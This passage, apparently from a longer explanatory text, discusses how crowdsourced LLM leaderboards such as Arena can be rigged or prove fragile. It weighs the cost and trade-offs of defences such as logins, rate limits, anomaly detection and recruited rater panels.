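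No company has publicly admitted to rigging votes for its own model. Companies can also distort rankings without insincere votes by testing many variants of one model and publishing only the best score.

### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even if every vote is sincere. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used a fast approximation to find influential votes, then removed those votes and recalculated the scores exactly. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

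Both decisive votes were surprising losses. The GPT-4 version in second place had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those two votes moved it to first. As in DPO training, a surprising vote has more influence than an expected one. A loss to a rival that a model is expected to beat 90% of the time lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal.

The two votes may have been sincere. An AI model that reviewed them labeled the choices atypical, but a person can prefer a weaker model's answer to a particular question. Huang, Shen and colleagues also tested results from 109,892 basketball games, where nobody votes, and found that removing 17 games changed the top team. The method measures how close the leaders are and how much the result depends on individual comparisons, not how many of them are dishonest.

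An attacker couldn't exploit this directly, because voters can't delete other people's votes, and removing two votes at random would rarely change the leader. It matters more for the platform's own filters, because removing a few suspicious users can determine which of two nearly tied models comes first. Arena reports that the new data pipeline it introduced in January 2026 changed the rankings only minimally, but warns of larger shifts where there are few votes. Readers can avoid some of the problem by treating models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, but Huang, Shen and colleagues also found rankings based on such intervals in which a sole leader lost that position after a few votes were removed.

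### What defences cost attackers and honest voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to the price of an attack:

total cost = preparation + accounts × price per account + interactions × price per interaction

The study's estimated cost without defences is $440, almost all of it for preparation. The table applies the formula to the 45,000 interactions that would have moved Gemini from second to first. The prices of accounts and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated users) are assumed for the example, while the $2.20 is the study's estimate.

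| Defence | Added cost for the attacker | Cost to honest voters |
|---|---|---|
| Login, with at most 50 interactions per account | $900, for 900 accounts at $1 each | Excludes people who want to stay anonymous and limits frequent users |
| A CAPTCHA for every interaction | $135, at 0.3 cents each | Interrupts everyone |
| Counting only prompts that nobody has used before | $99,000, at $2.20 each | Discards votes on common questions |

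Requiring login adds little protection by itself if accounts are cheap. Requiring a phone number would make each account more expensive, but would also exclude people who don't want to share theirs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues add that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous, so the remaining votes could be less representative of ordinary use.

Requiring accounts is a stronger defence when combined with a rate limit, because an attacker then needs more accounts or more time. The study suggests setting the limit at the median user's activity, but that would restrict about half of all honest users, including enthusiasts who contribute many careful votes. A limit for each IP address also treats everyone on a shared office or university network as one person.

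Counting only new prompts looks like a much stronger defence, but according to the study it may not work when the attacker can identify a model especially easily. This is most likely when a company promotes its own model, and a large AI company could afford $99,000 anyway. The defence is more useful against someone hoping to win a small bet.

*Anomaly detection* looks for voters whose choices differ from those of ordinary users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested a statistical check that wrongly flags 1% of honest voters, or 10,000 in every million. People with unusual needs, such as those who write in a language that only a few models handle well, may be more likely to be flagged. The check caught attackers who voted randomly on comparisons that didn't include the model they were targeting, but not those who used the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters.

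Publishing slightly altered scores would make it harder for attackers to imitate honest voters. Honest voters judge the answers themselves, so an attacker who copied the altered ranking would stand out. In the simulations, adding more noise to the scores improved detection but made the leaderboard less accurate for every reader. Arena has instead moved towards openness, publishing its ranking code and making a fraction of its data available for audits. Outsiders need such data to check the platform, but the difference between five places and three in the test by Min and colleagues suggests that a full voting history would also help attackers.

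Min and colleagues tried three defences. Suspending users who gave the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one of the simplest attacks and would affect few honest people. A check for unusual voting patterns worked until attackers mixed in some ordinary votes, which cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced their gain by less than 15%. The third defence discarded votes that contradicted a clear favourite. Even in its strictest form, it reduced the gain only from about ten places to six or seven.

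Like other methods that drop unlikely answers, the third filter discards some sincere votes. If one model has beaten another 80% of the time, the strictest version removes every vote for the other, so a model that started badly has trouble recovering.

Filtering voters by how often they agree with others can remove honest people from public leaderboards too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and no time limit. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Reliability weights also help little with a visitor who votes only twice.

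No combination of these defences can stop an attacker with enough money. Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could hire many real people to vote from their own accounts. Defences can make rigging expensive enough to deter individuals, but a company that stands to gain millions from first place has a much larger budget.

### Recruited raters

An operator can instead choose who votes. Verifying raters' identities makes it much harder for an outsider to add thousands of false votes, and the operator can check raters' work with gold questions and hidden repeats. MT-Bench, which uses expert judgements on 80 carefully written questions, produced the most stable of the AI rankings that Huang, Shen and colleagues tested. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgements (2.74%), compared with 0.003% for Arena.

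Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this stability to the expert raters and the questions. The experts are probably not the main reason, because a version of MT-Bench with AI judges was also stable. Changing its ranking required removing 1.67% of the judgements. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them can be wider than on a leaderboard with dozens. A recruited panel comparing two nearly equal models could produce a ranking as fragile as Arena's.

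Recruiting raters also costs far more than open voting. At $2 per comparison, the rate in the earlier example, 1,000 comparisons of a new model would cost $2,000, and 82 million would cost $164 million. Paid raters bring back the problems of careless and outsourced work. They also represent a narrower group, and ratings can depend on which group is chosen. Huang, Nasr and colleagues cite research in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated AI-generated text very differently than school teachers did. Arena's voters judge answers to questions they wanted to ask, an advantage that is lost when a panel works from prepared questions.

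The operator of an open leaderboard could still audit it with a small panel of trusted raters. The panel would compare models on a random sample of real prompts, and the operator would investigate any model that does much better with the public than with the panel. With 1,000 comparisons per model, the panel's margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, or 22 Arena points. That is small enough to detect a large boost, but not the 17 points that 50 false votes can add to a new model's score. An honest difference in taste between the panel and the public could also produce a gap, so the operator would need other evidence, such as account records, before removing any votes.
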